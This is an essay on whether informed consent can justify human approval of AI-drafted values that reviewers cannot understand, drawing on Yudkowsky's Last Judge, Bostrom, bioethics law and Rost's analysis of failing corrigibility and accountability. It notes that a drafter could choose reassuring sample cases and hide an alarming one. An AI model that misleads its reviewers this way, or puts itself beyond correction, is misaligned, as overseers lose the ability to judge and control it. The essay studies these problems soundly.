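# Informed Consent as a Standard for Approving AI-Drafted Values That Reviewers Cannot Understand

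## The approval step and the doctrine of informed consent

Informed consent is the permission that a capable person gives after learning the relevant facts, understanding them and choosing freely. Doctors must get it before they operate, and scientists must get it before they experiment on people. Operating without it can wrong a patient even if the operation cures her. Philosophers defend the requirement on several grounds. The best known are protection from harm and respect for autonomy.

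Some proposals for advanced artificial intelligence include a step that resembles a request for consent. An AI system, called the drafter, works out and proposes a value specification, which is a statement, in words or in formal terms, of the values an AI system is to act on. People called reviewers then approve or reject the draft. The specification takes effect only if they approve it, and this step is called ratification.

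People have never managed to write down their values in a form that a powerful machine could safely follow, which is the reason for giving the drafting to an AI that may do it better. But an AI skilled enough to be worth asking may draft values that its reviewers cannot judge, and then it is unclear what their approval means.

In an invented case, twelve reviewers have a month to accept or reject a 400-page draft. They are intelligent, conscientious adults, and nobody threatens or bribes them. They can follow most of the draft, which deals in plain language with matters like honesty and privacy. They cannot follow Clause 7, a formal rule in many lines of notation for weighing the interests of people alive now against those of people who will live later. The drafter supplies a two-page summary in ordinary words, and all twelve read it and find it sensible. If they vote yes, have they consented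 to Clause 7?

### Where the approval step comes from

The idea of a human check on values worked out by a machine is more than twenty years old. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes those improved people would share. He did not want programmers to write in their own morals because he expected them to get some wrong. The resulting specification would be calculated rather than written by a person, and the programmers could either inspect it before launch or launch without looking.

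Yudkowsky saw problems both with giving reviewers a veto and with launching an AI without checking the outcome. He argued that a reviewer's horror is poor evidence of a mistake. If Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, he thought, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have doubted abolition itself if it led there. Any good future will contain something that horrifies people in the present, so giving them a veto may block moral progress. But he also opposed launching without a check, because his general rule of safety was not to trust a mechanism until you have seen it work better than you do. He tentatively proposed a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single bit to approve or reject it. He left open whether a mature theory would call for one.

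Yudkowsky limits the judge to a single bit because a judge who could send back amendments would be writing the values, which he regarded as a way of taking over the world. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he writes. He limits repeated attempts for the same reason. If the first procedure fails, the programmers may try others, up to about three in all. He notes that a choice among three gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-two logarithm of three). By the same arithmetic, picking a pleasing one from sixteen candidates would give them four bits. He considers anyone who needs more than three tries incompetent.

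The Judge's task would not be easy. In one of Yudkowsky's cases, the majority's extrapolated wishes let infants go their own way and grow into minds that never become human adults. The Judge sees the bereft parents, reads the learned philosophical justification, and has to decide whether this is a reason to shut the system down. Yudkowsky admits that if he wrote out ten questions like this he would not get ten right answers. Yet a good deal rests on the Judge. When a questioner worries that the extrapolated majority might coerce a minority, the reply is that the Judge has to say yes first. (Thomas Cederborg, a later critic, argues that adding a Last Judge does not make the choice of what values to aim at any less urgent.)

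For Yudkowsky, humanity is supposed to have its say through the extrapolation itself, and the Judge is there to catch a malfunction, as a safety inspector would. He never treats the Judge's yes as humanity's permission. Reviewers who ratify a draft may be doing both an inspector's job, which requires being able to detect faults, and a patient's job of giving permission, which requires knowing what they are permitting.

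Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a website for explaining AI alignment, keeps the Judge but adds heavier precautions. It gives the example of ancient Greeks who built such a system. If they peek at the result, they find a future without glorious deaths in combat and want to overrule it. If they virtuously refuse to peek, a fault in their work may turn their world into paperclips. The suggested compromise is again to have one person look and return one bit. If the bit is 0, the programmers receive no other information. The volunteer might even sit in a room with explosives that go off at a 0.

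Arbital also describes a check that involves no living reader. The system extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project and has this simulated electorate vote up or down on the result for everyone. A failed vote leads to a fallback version, and a second failed vote leads to a safe shutdown. The simulated voters understand the proposal by construction, which removes the comprehension problem. But the contributors themselves have not voted, so the outcome is only a prediction of what they would say.

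Ten years after Yudkowsky's paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the approval step "ratification" in chapter 13 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that the designers of a superintelligent system would have to settle its goals, its decision theory, its way of forming beliefs, and finally ratification. This last choice covers whether people should review the AI's plans before the plans take effect, and by what procedure. Bostrom considers using an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, to forecast what a "sovereign", a system that acts in the world on its own, would do once running. The forecast might avert a catastrophe, but the project's sponsors might also learn things about the future that make them less willing to leave matters to the system.

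This arrangement has a weakness that affects every later version of it. If the builders have failed to convey some nuance of human value to their system, an oracle that learned from the same lessons is poorly equipped to point out the omission. The reviewers would have to find the gap themselves, and they can do that only if they understand what they are reviewing.

### What AI developers do now

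AI companies do nothing so ambitious at present, though they do publish value specifications. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new one for its Claude models, a long document in prose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two human lead authors, three other people and "several Claude models", and acknowledges feedback from colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic's web edition describes it as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. Anthropic aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it, but admits that the model's behaviour may fall short.

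Models help write the document and then help apply it to themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that during training, the model uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses, so the company does not rely on human feedback alone. People still lead the drafting, however, and any patient reader can follow the finished text.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents OpenAI's Model Spec, a comparable document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. For an earlier revision, OpenAI drew on feedback about the first version, alignment research and experience with models in use. It also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The public made suggestions and OpenAI decided what to do with them, whereas in the draft-and-approve design the machine makes the suggestions and people decide.

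An Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement published by Fortune that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways, and that specifying the behaviour is not enough. By the same reasoning, when an AI drafts the values, the people reviewing them need to understand its reasons.

### Four ways of not understanding a draft

Reviewers might fail to understand a draft for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

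The simplest obstacle to understanding is length. The 400 pages in the example come to about thirteen a day, which a diligent reader can manage. Nobody could read a draft of 400,000 pages in the same time, even if every sentence were clear. The reviewers could divide the pages among thousands of helpers, but then nobody would have read the whole draft, and a harmless-looking clause on page 9 may depend for its effect on a definition on page 310,000.

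The reviewers' first difficulty with Clause 7 is its technical form. Someone with the right training could read the notation, so the reviewers could study it or hire a mathematician they trust. Yudkowsky measures difficulties of this sort by "distance", which is roughly how hard it would be to explain to a person what she would want on reflection. At short distance, she readily agrees once someone explains. At medium distance, she needs extended education and argument before it looks obvious to her. A month may be too little for medium distance, but more time would help.

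More time does not help when nobody can trace the consequences. Suppose Clause 7 were a simple rule that counts a person who lives *t* years from now as 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of a person who lives today. Somebody who lives 500 years from now would count for about 1/145 of one of us if *r* were 1 per cent, and about three-fifths if *r* were 0.1 per cent. Reviewers could understand every symbol and check the arithmetic, but they still would not know what they were approving. Nobody, the drafter included, can say what the rule would lead a powerful AI system to do over five centuries, because that depends on how many people will live, what will threaten them and what the system will find it can do about those threats. The Clause 7 of the example is worse, since its weights depend on one another and on forecasts of future populations, so the twelve can neither read its notation nor trace its effects.

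Finally, people may lack the concepts they would need to understand the values. This is hard to illustrate, because human readers can probably grasp anything a human writer can describe. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer therefore uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants have brought humans to serve them, according to the ants' own concepts of what is good for ants, and he describes the outcome in seven fictional memoirs by the humans. In the second memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them beside ant colonies and spear them right away, though sometimes not before the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants would think this worse than having no humans around if they knew about it, but they can't know, because they can't form the concept of an anteater farm.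 Conitzer contrasts this with the standard AI safety disaster, a machine that turns everything into paperclips, which a human could at least have foreseen.

We can add a vote by the ants to Conitzer's chapter, which has none. The humans would have no way to ask the ants about anteater farms. They could ask whether to kill more anteaters, a question ants can grasp, but the ants' enthusiastic yes would not show whether they accept the farms.

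The opposite policy, doing only what the ants can understand, also does harm. In the fifth memoir the humans may study the world freely but may act only in ways that ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, they steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. In the seventh memoir the humans no longer ask the ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences infers what the ants would want if they could comprehend the options, and decides, after some controversy, that a few of them would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Yudkowsky wanted an AI system to do more or less the same for humankind. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, since ants that could comprehend such options would be different creatures. If the Council instead maximised ant pleasure minus ant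 pain, it would be acting on its own opinion of what is good for ants.

This may not carry over to people, and Conitzer lists some reasons why. AI systems might outdo us only modestly, so that a talented person could almost keep up on any single subject given a lifetime, and people could still contribute usefully to decisions. He finds it implausible that human intelligence is already near a ceiling, since it arose so recently. He takes the idea that language and culture, perhaps with AI help, can keep extending human understanding more seriously, but he sees no reason to be confident that nothing important lies beyond it. As evidence he cites quantum physics, which is still unintuitive after a century. The example is weaker than it looks, because physicists calculate with quantum theory every day, and a physicist who approves the purchase of a laser knows what she is approving.

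So the ants are an extreme case, and it is not clear that human reviewers will ever be in their position. But the reviewers could not tell if they were. Clause 7 looks the same to the twelve whether they could understand it after a year of mathematics or could never understand it, and the two-page summary reads equally well in both cases.

### The doctrine

Patients have long had to live with medical decisions they are badly placed to judge, and for most of medicine's history doctors did not ask for their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* includes a passage from the ancient Hippocratic tradition that advises the physician to conceal most things from the patient. The assumption that the doctor knows best lasted well into the twentieth century. The doctrine of informed consent, which displaced it, developed partly in research and partly in the courts.

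The founding document for consent in research is the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which American judges included in their judgment on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. It opens by calling the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". The person must have the legal capacity to consent, be free to choose without force or fraud, and know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision.

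The Belmont Report of 1979 put these demands in the form that most people now learn. An American national commission wrote it after the public found out that government doctors at Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades left black men with syphilis untreated in order to study the disease. The report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Information, which later writers usually call disclosure, means telling the person what bears on the decision. Comprehension means that she actually understands what the researchers tell her. They must adapt their explanations to her and check whether she has understood, and the duty to check grows with the risk. The commission thought they should sometimes give her an oral or written test. Voluntariness excludes threats and undue influence, such as an excessive reward.

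In *What do international ethics guidelines say*, Bernabe, van Thiel and van Delden (2016) extracted every "ought" from five well-known sets of guidelines, including the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report. After merging duplicates they had 386, of which only 8.2 per cent appeared in at least three of the five documents. When they sorted all 386 into twelve topics, informed consent had the highest level of agreement. Informed consent therefore has more agreement behind it than any other part of research ethics that could serve as a standard for ratification, though agreement among guidelines for biomedical research does not establish that the standard fits a vote on values.

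A person must have capacity, the ability to make the decision at all, before information, comprehension and voluntariness matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when a patient lacks capacity, authority passes to her advance directive or to a proxy who decides for her. Capacity is relative to the decision, so someone with moderate dementia may be able to refuse a blood test but unable to choose between two cancer treatments. Lawyers would not conclude that the twelve reviewers lack capacity for Clause 7. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, for example, an adult lacks capacity only if her inability to decide comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The reviewers have no such impairment, and their question is too hard for any capable adult. The capacity test was designed to separate patients who can decide from patients who cannot, not to deal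 with questions that no one can decide.

In cases about medical treatment, courts argued mostly about how much a doctor must tell the patient. The older standard was professional custom, which required a doctor to disclose what other doctors customarily would. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). The surgeon William Spence had operated on nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury's back without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about one in a hundred. After the operation Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. The court held that the patient's need for information determines what a doctor must disclose. A risk is material, and the doctor must mention it, if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant. Many American states nevertheless kept the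 older standard.

The United Kingdom did not adopt a test much like the one in *Canterbury* until 2015, when the Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small and expected that women who heard of the problem would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did stick, and the boy was born with severe disabilities. The court added that a doctor must also disclose a risk if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it.

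The judges in *Montgomery* also said that a doctor does not fulfil her duty by bombarding the patient with technical information the patient cannot reasonably be expected to grasp, or by routinely demanding a signature on a form. This applies almost directly to Clause 7. The drafter has literally disclosed everything, because the twelve reviewers have the clause's full text. But by the *Montgomery* standard the notation hardly counts as disclosure, so the two-page summary has to give the reviewers all the information they need to consent.

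According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person consents to what someone else does to her "under a certain description". A man who agrees to an examination for testicular cancer has agreed to let a doctor touch him only for that purpose. The reviewers have two descriptions of Clause 7, the notation and the summary. They understand the summary, but the notation will take effect. Unlike a patient who agrees to an operation, they are also voting on values that would govern other people's lives as well as their own.

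Refusal has to meet a lower standard than consent. A patient who turns down a safe and useful operation because she has misunderstood the medical facts has not made an informed choice, yet doctors still may not operate on her against her will. According to the encyclopedia entry, refusal of an intervention in the body often stands even when the patient lacks the knowledge or capacity to consent autonomously. Yudkowsky reached a similar view from engineering, since he wanted his system to be conservative about a yes and to listen carefully for a no. If the twelve reject Clause 7 because they cannot follow it, their lack of understanding does not weaken the rejection.

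The reviewers' approval is harder to classify, and it can be read in three ways. If they understood enough from the summary, it may be valid consent, which makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the people who consent. It may be deference, in which the reviewers accept the clause without understanding the reasons for it because they trust the drafter or whoever vouches for the drafter. Or it may be an empty formality, a vote that satisfies the procedure but has no bearing on whether anyone should put Clause 7 into effect.

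## What consent is for, and whether those purposes apply to values

Hospitals make patients fast before a general anaesthetic because an unconscious person can choke on what comes up from her stomach. Someone having only a small local injection can usually eat beforehand, because the reason for the rule doesn't apply to her. Informed consent also has one or more purposes. For the twelve reviewers' approval of Clause 7 to count as valid consent, the reasons for asking patients should also apply, at least roughly, to asking people to approve values.

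According to *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics*, there is no canonical account of what justifies informed consent or what goals it serves, although textbooks usually cite respect for autonomy as if that were obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven possible justifications and raises serious objections to each.

### Reasons for asking the patient

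The most obvious purpose of consent is to protect people from harm. Researchers may push a study too hard, and doctors may be careless or overconfident, so participants and patients can refuse. Bioethicists usually add John Stuart Mill's argument that people judge their own good better than outsiders do and care about it more. For example, a surgeon's training doesn't teach him what a patient wants from the rest of her life.

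Still, patients sometimes refuse treatment that every doctor, every relative and later the patients themselves think best. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of many independent judges who are each right more often than not is very likely to be right, which suggests that a group of doctors would judge better than one frightened patient. The encyclopedia entry also describes hypothetical algorithms that reliably predict which patients will later be glad of an intervention they refused. A drafter able to write values for everybody could probably predict the same about the twelve. If it correctly predicts that they would all be glad of Clause 7 after living under it for ten years, they may not be the best judges of their own good.

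That forecast should not settle much. People adapt to the values around them, so the reviewers may end up glad only because they have changed. The drafter could also forecast well without caring about the reviewers' good as they do. But Clause 7 undercuts the protective argument more simply, because many of the people whose good is at stake will live centuries from now, and the reviewers have no inside knowledge of them.

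Research on anonymised health records raises a similar problem. The main danger is a breach of data security, which few patients can assess. The encyclopedia entry suggests that asking each patient may therefore protect nobody, and that better law, better computer security and a democratic decision about the remaining risk would do more. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* argues for consent because people also need to guard against stigma, loss of privacy and distrust, and to act on their own views of what research should serve. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a patient can judge whether she minds researchers using her psychiatric history even though she cannot judge the encryption. Similarly, reviewers can judge the draft's plain-language clauses on privacy but not clause 7.

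Since the 1970s most bioethicists have preferred to justify consent by appeal to autonomy, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress compare to a government's management of its own territory. Autonomy explains why doctors may not force a transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness who refuses it on religious grounds, even to save her life. But autonomy alone does not determine which matters are a person's to decide. A patient who demands the next available kidney ahead of her turn has made an autonomous choice, but nobody owes her the kidney. We need some other principle to settle that, and it may explain the need for consent without any appeal to autonomy.

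The reviewers do have a right to settle some parts of the draft by personal choice, such as the rules on what an AI system may do with their medical records. But they have no more right to set the weight of a person in the year 2500 this way than the patient has to jump the queue, however much or little a person must understand to choose autonomously. Some writers appeal instead to Immanuel Kant's idea of respect for persons, but Kant tied respect to what people could rationally agree to, not to what they have actually agreed to. On that view, the content of Clause 7 is what matters, and the vote is at most a clue to it.

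A more modest account treats consent as a barrier against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. History supports this account. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* traces the codes that made consent indispensable back to a series of scandals, including the Nazi experiments and Tuskegee. But suppose a doctor explains everything honestly and well, then finds that her patient still misunderstands a crucial risk. She should try again, and preventing abuse cannot be the reason, because no one has abused the patient.

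The abuse argument applies fully to Clause 7, since a developer could hide a self-serving rule in the notation and write a reassuring summary that the twelve reviewers would approve. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, philosophers who defend a version of the argument, hold that deterring abuse requires that people can get the relevant information when they suspect something, not that every patient absorb every risk. One independent mathematician with access to the full text would protect the reviewers better than twelve careful readings of the summary, provided a mathematician can decipher the clause.

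O'Neill has also defended consent for the sake of public trust. If people learned that doctors examined patients by force, they might stop following medical advice or giving their organs, even if the examinations were harmless. The trouble is that secrecy would then excuse a great deal. Whether a doctor may slip a patient a drug does not depend on whether a laboratory could detect it later. With Clause 7, a vote might well reassure the public, and reassurance is all this argument calls for. A ratification by people who understood nothing would serve as well as any other until somebody found out. (Whether the reviewers have good grounds to trust the drafter is a different matter from whether a vote makes the public trusting.)

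Non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control, gets more attention in political philosophy than in bioethics. It supports requiring consent in medicine because patients depend on doctors and know much less than they do. The gap is wider in research, which may be why research subjects have a special right to withdraw at any time. The argument does not easily explain why we still expect doctors to ask for consent when they are supervised too closely to mistreat anyone with impunity.

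This justification strengthens more than any other as the gap in knowledge widens, and the gap between the drafter and its reviewers may be wider than any in medicine. It is less clear what reviewers gain from a vote. A veto over values they cannot judge is a crude form of control, but it does let them block those values. The right to withdraw may matter more. The encyclopedia entry suggests that a person perhaps cannot sign away the right to leave a clinical trial, much as she cannot sell herself into slavery. A specification that nobody could revoke after ratification would be like a trial that participants could not leave.

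Finally, many people feel that the body is special. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin explained that if his architect ignores his wishes, he can move to another house, but "I cannot move from my body." Suppose a magic wand could cure an unwilling patient without touching her. If using it would still be wrong, then forced treatment is not wrong only because it physically intrudes on the body. Clause 7 involves no physical contact either. But Dworkin's reason was that people cannot escape their bodies, and they also could not escape a powerful AI system that acted on Clause 7 everywhere. They could, however, stop using a chatbot whose published values they disliked.

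### Treating one patient and setting values for everyone

The last candidate on the list is self-ownership. If I own my body, I can let a surgeon operate on it. This does little to explain why the surgeon must tell me anything, but it does show whose permission is needed. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes each person as having a "perimeter of rights", which consent relaxes in a limited way for a particular purpose. A patient can relax only her own perimeter. Similarly, the twelve reviewers can waive their own claims against an AI system that acts on Clause 7, but the specification will govern everyone, and the reviewers cannot waive other people's claims.

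A treatment is also limited in scope, and a patient consents only to what has been described to her. Clause 7 would apply to any decision that affects both present and future people, whether about energy, medicine, debt or building on a flood plain. Neither the reviewers nor the drafter can list those decisions. Bioethicists usually disapprove of a patient agreeing in advance to whatever her doctor decides, and approving Clause 7 is closer to that than to consenting to an operation.

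A patient can also withdraw her consent at any time, even on the way to the operating theatre, whereas a person who sells a car or casts a vote cannot take it back later. The encyclopedia entry infers from this difference that the point of consent in medicine may be continuing control rather than a single authorisation. Ratification, as its proposers have described it, is a single authorisation.

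Medical consent also differs in that the two parties share an aim before anyone asks for it. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, compared the two fields and found that a patient who reaches the consent form has already accepted the aim of treatment. She wants to be well, and she has chosen a doctor over a faith healer, so the form only asks her to weigh the risks of the means. People often don't agree on the aim of a technology. Opponents of new mobile phone masts, in one of Asveld's examples, dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers", so they were objecting to the purpose as much as to the radiation. Asveld concluded that consent to technology needs wider debate than consent to treatment, and gives the individual less decisive authority. Reviewers of a value specification are deciding on the aim itself, and the medical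 consent procedure has no step for debating aims because medicine has not needed one.

Public policy has such steps, and it mostly proceeds without individual consent. Governments change traffic rules that affect accident rates on a large scale, sometimes as an experiment, and few people think each driver must agree. Many people accept smoke-free bar laws that pressure smokers by adding to the stigma of smoking, although they would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's smell for the same purpose. If Clause 7 is policy, the lack of consent from billions of people is not a special defect.

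But the stakes favor requiring consent. The encyclopedia entry suggests that the case for full, formal consent strengthens as an intervention becomes riskier, more far-reaching, more controversial and more bound up with values, as the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision, and as the body part concerned becomes more private. All but the last of these fit Clause 7. So the clause resembles a policy in its reach and major surgery in its seriousness. We tolerate serious policies without individual consent because elections, courts, a hostile press and the chance to repeal bad laws protect us instead. These protections work only if someone on the outside can tell that a law is bad.

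### Rulers and ruled with comparable minds

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed, without stating it, that governors and governed have minds of roughly the same kind. John Rawls and Philip Pettit, the main modern theorist of non-domination, both relied on this assumption. Rawls required that citizens be able to accept the reasons given for the use of power, so they must be able to understand those reasons. Pettit required that citizens be able to contest interference, so they must be able to tell when it is arbitrary.

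Rost tests the assumption on a fairly benign imaginary arrangement in which an AI system far more capable than any human institution holds a limited constitutional office, such as checking that states comply with treaties. People can override or dissolve the office and must renew it periodically, and the system at least tries to do its job. Rost then applies six conditions that we normally expect independent bodies such as central banks to meet.

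| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what the office does, question it and impose sanctions | Fails for now; technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the office or shut it down | Fails for now, and the classification is open to dispute |
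| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what the office does | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The office acts only where lower levels cannot, and its remit does not creep | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| Institutional resilience | The wider system survives if the office fails | Structural failure that better design might repair |

Rost calls a failure structural if it persists however people build the arrangement and worsens as the gap in ability grows. The system's remit expands because a more capable system can always show that it would do the next job better too, and legislatures may sensibly hand that job over. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system, though several systems that check each other might help. Non-domination fails even if the system is kind, because it still has unchecked power to interfere.

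The finding on legitimacy depends on the difference between opaque reasoning, which people cannot understand because they lack access to it, and incomprehensible reasoning, which they could not understand even with complete access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the workings a trade secret. COMPAS was opaque, but anyone with access could have understood it. Clause 7 is opaque to the twelve, but nobody can yet tell whether it is also incomprehensible. Rost concedes that if it is merely opaque, engineers could fix the legitimacy failure.

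The conditions also stop working as separate safeguards when overseers cannot judge the performance at all. Understanding reasons, demanding answers and contesting decisions all depend on that ability, so they fail together. By contrast, a central bank that explains itself badly may still have to face a committee of legislators, who can replace its leaders. Adding a hearing, an appeals panel and a yearly review would therefore do little to strengthen ratification if the people conducting them have only the two-page summary, because they will all miss the same things.

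One objection is that Rost's conditions guarantee the result, because they come from democratic theory, which values reasons that citizens can follow, and the test case is by definition a mind they cannot follow. Rost replies that the same conditions produce different results for existing institutions, with central banks doing rather well and secret sentencing software rather badly. That shows the conditions can tell one human institution from another, but not that a superhuman one could ever have been judged legitimate. Rost's better reply is that the failure shows how much our ideas of legitimate rule depend on an assumption that has always held. Someone who cares only about good results could reject Rawls and Pettit altogether, but would still need a way to tell whether the results were good.

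The drafter of Clause 7 is in a weaker position than Rost's office-holder, because it has no power until people vote. On the day of the vote, the reviewers can still refuse, and the people who run the project can still switch the drafter off. They would give up some of that advantage by ratifying.

### Societal informed consent

Some writers have proposed extending the medical standard to whole societies. *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (Green, 2023) starts with a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, who has signed none of the forms the buyer signed. Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, thinks this is inconsistent in a culture that requires signatures for surgery and phone apps. He expects corporate lawyers to keep deciding which risks the public bears if nothing changes.

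Green's complaint is fair, and it is basically about abuse and domination, since other people expose the pedestrian to danger without giving her any say. His remedy is less distinctive. He admits that sending a detailed form to everyone in the United States would be "incredibly impractical", so he turns to elected representatives and a society-wide conversation, which is how democracies already make policy. He does not explain what people would have to understand before society could consent, or what would count as society's refusal. Without those conditions, calling the procedure "consent" gives it moral weight but not the features that justify that weight.

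The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger regarded new technology as an experiment on society that should be judged by informed consent. When nobody can identify all the subjects, Martin and Schinzinger proposed widely publishing the information a rational person would need, in understandable form, and getting consent from a proxy group whose members share the interests and exposure of the people at risk. Twelve reviewers acting for humankind would be such a group, though an implausibly small one.

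Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, gives reasons why even this version fails. If the group must be unanimous, any one member can block a technology however great its benefits. If a majority is enough, the minority has not consented, and it is doubtful that the result still counts as consent. The information a rational person would need may also not exist, because the risks of a new technology are often unknown and not merely uncertain. All of these objections apply to Clause 7, whose effects over five centuries nobody can describe, even in a form that reviewers could not understand.

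Van de Poel therefore replaces informed consent with four conditions based on the principle behind it, respect for autonomy. The experiment's subjects must have information about it, democratically legitimate bodies must approve it, and the subjects must be able to influence how it runs and to withdraw. Because a democratic majority might otherwise sacrifice a few people for the rest, he adds protection for vulnerable people, a fair spread of hazards and benefits, and reversal of harm, or compensation where reversal is impossible. The list is sensible, but withdrawal is hard to apply to an AI's values. A town can refuse a pilot scheme for driverless buses, but a person cannot opt out of the values of a system that acts on the whole world, so withdrawal would have to mean collective repeal.

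*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical treatment of how a society should combine its members' judgments about which options are acceptable. Each voter reports how much she likes every option and which options she finds acceptable. Society then withholds consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it burdens a minority disproportionately, or if a clearly better option is available. Under one of the rules for minorities, a group of *s* voters out of *n* who all find an option unacceptable can block it if there is a set of options, making up more than 1 − *s*/*n* of the total, that every one of them likes better.

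If the twelve panel members choose among ten versions of Clause 7, any three of them can block a version by agreeing on at least eight others that they prefer, which protects a minority. When the only options are the drafter's single version and leaving things as they are, the same rule requires seven of the twelve to block either one, so a minority has no special power. This safeguard therefore works poorly in a take-it-or-leave-it vote, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted for his Last Judge. Offering more versions would help the minority, but it would also give the panel more of the influence over the outcome that he was trying to limit.

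The scheme improves on Green's conversation because it specifies when a society has refused. Tests on five datasets, drawn from elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas, suggest that the safeguards matter in practice, because rules that lacked a safeguard in theory also violated it on the data. But the scheme assumes that people have attitudes to the options. The twelve have attitudes only to the summary, and counting those more fairly will not turn them into attitudes to the notation. Dong and colleagues remark that a reader may replace "consent" with "approval" throughout their paper without misunderstanding it, and "approval" is the more accurate word for Clause 7.

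### The purposes that carry over

Informed consent serves several purposes, and some can be served without the others. In *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research*, Dickert and colleagues (2017) identify seven functions of consent in research, including transparency, control, welfare and trust, whereas the standard view includes only respect for autonomy. They think these functions deserve particular attention when there are obstacles to consent.

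Consent's purpose of informing people applies to values almost unchanged. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* cites findings that many research subjects want to know they are in a study even when nobody needs their permission. Likewise, the public should hear that an AI system will act on Clause 7, and what the clause's drafter and critics believe it will do, whether or not there is a vote. The purpose of preventing abuse also applies, though the protection comes from independent people who can read the notation rather than from the number of signatures. Non-domination applies most strongly, and it calls for the power to refuse the clause and, just as much, to repeal it later.

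Informed consent protects people's welfare and their authority over their own lives. These purposes apply to AI-drafted values only in clauses about matters the reviewers understand and have a right to decide, such as their own privacy. Consent also produces trust as a by-product, and that trust is worth having if the procedure deserves it.

Consent in medicine can make permissible an operation that would otherwise be an assault, but this function does not carry over to approving values for other people. *Money matters*, a critique of the attempt to extend informed consent to hospital bills, calls it the permissive function and separates it from the function of informing patients about risk. The twelve reviewers could give this kind of permission for themselves, if they understood enough, but not for anyone else. They need no one's permission to refuse Clause 7, though refusing may still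 do harm if the clause is good and the alternative worse, and most of the people harmed would not be on the panel.

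## Disclosure: what reviewers would have to be told

The twelve reviewers have the full text of Clause 7, which they cannot understand, and a readable two-page summary. Somebody had to decide what to include in the summary. Doctors make the same kind of decision, because patients can't learn every fact about their treatment and nobody expects them to. A volunteer in a drug trial, for example, needs to know the main risks but not much about the history of the disease.

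### Three standards of disclosure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the three standards that courts have used for what a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires whatever doctors customarily mention, the reasonable person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and the individual standard requires whatever this particular patient would find pertinent, given her own and possibly unreasonable idea of what is good.

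The professional standard offers almost no guidance on Clause 7, because there is no profession of drafting values for AI systems. The drafter's nearest colleagues would be other AI drafters, and if their habits set the standard, AI systems would decide among themselves how much to tell people. The drafter might instead follow economists, who usually state their discount rate when they compare present and future costs, but this would add only a number to the summary.

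The reasonable person standard requires much more. The simple version of the clause discounts people by a fixed rate *r* for each year between them and us, and a reasonable reviewer would want an example. Suppose an AI system can save either a million people now or a hundred million people 500 years from now. If *r* is 1 per cent, the hundred million count as about 690,000, so the system saves the million. If *r* is 0.1 per cent, they count as about 61 million, so the system saves them instead. A reviewer learns more about the clause from this example than from a proof of the formula. She would also want to know which rates the drafter rejected, how sure it is of its choice, whether the developer stands to gain, and whether anybody can repeal the clause later.

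The real Clause 7 is more complicated, so the drafter could offer only sample cases, which it would choose itself. It could present twelve accurate, reassuring cases and leave out an alarming thirteenth. Bioethicists already disagree about a milder form of this, in which a doctor begins and ends a prognosis with the hopeful news. Letting the reviewers, or a hostile critic, pick the cases that the drafter must work through would help.

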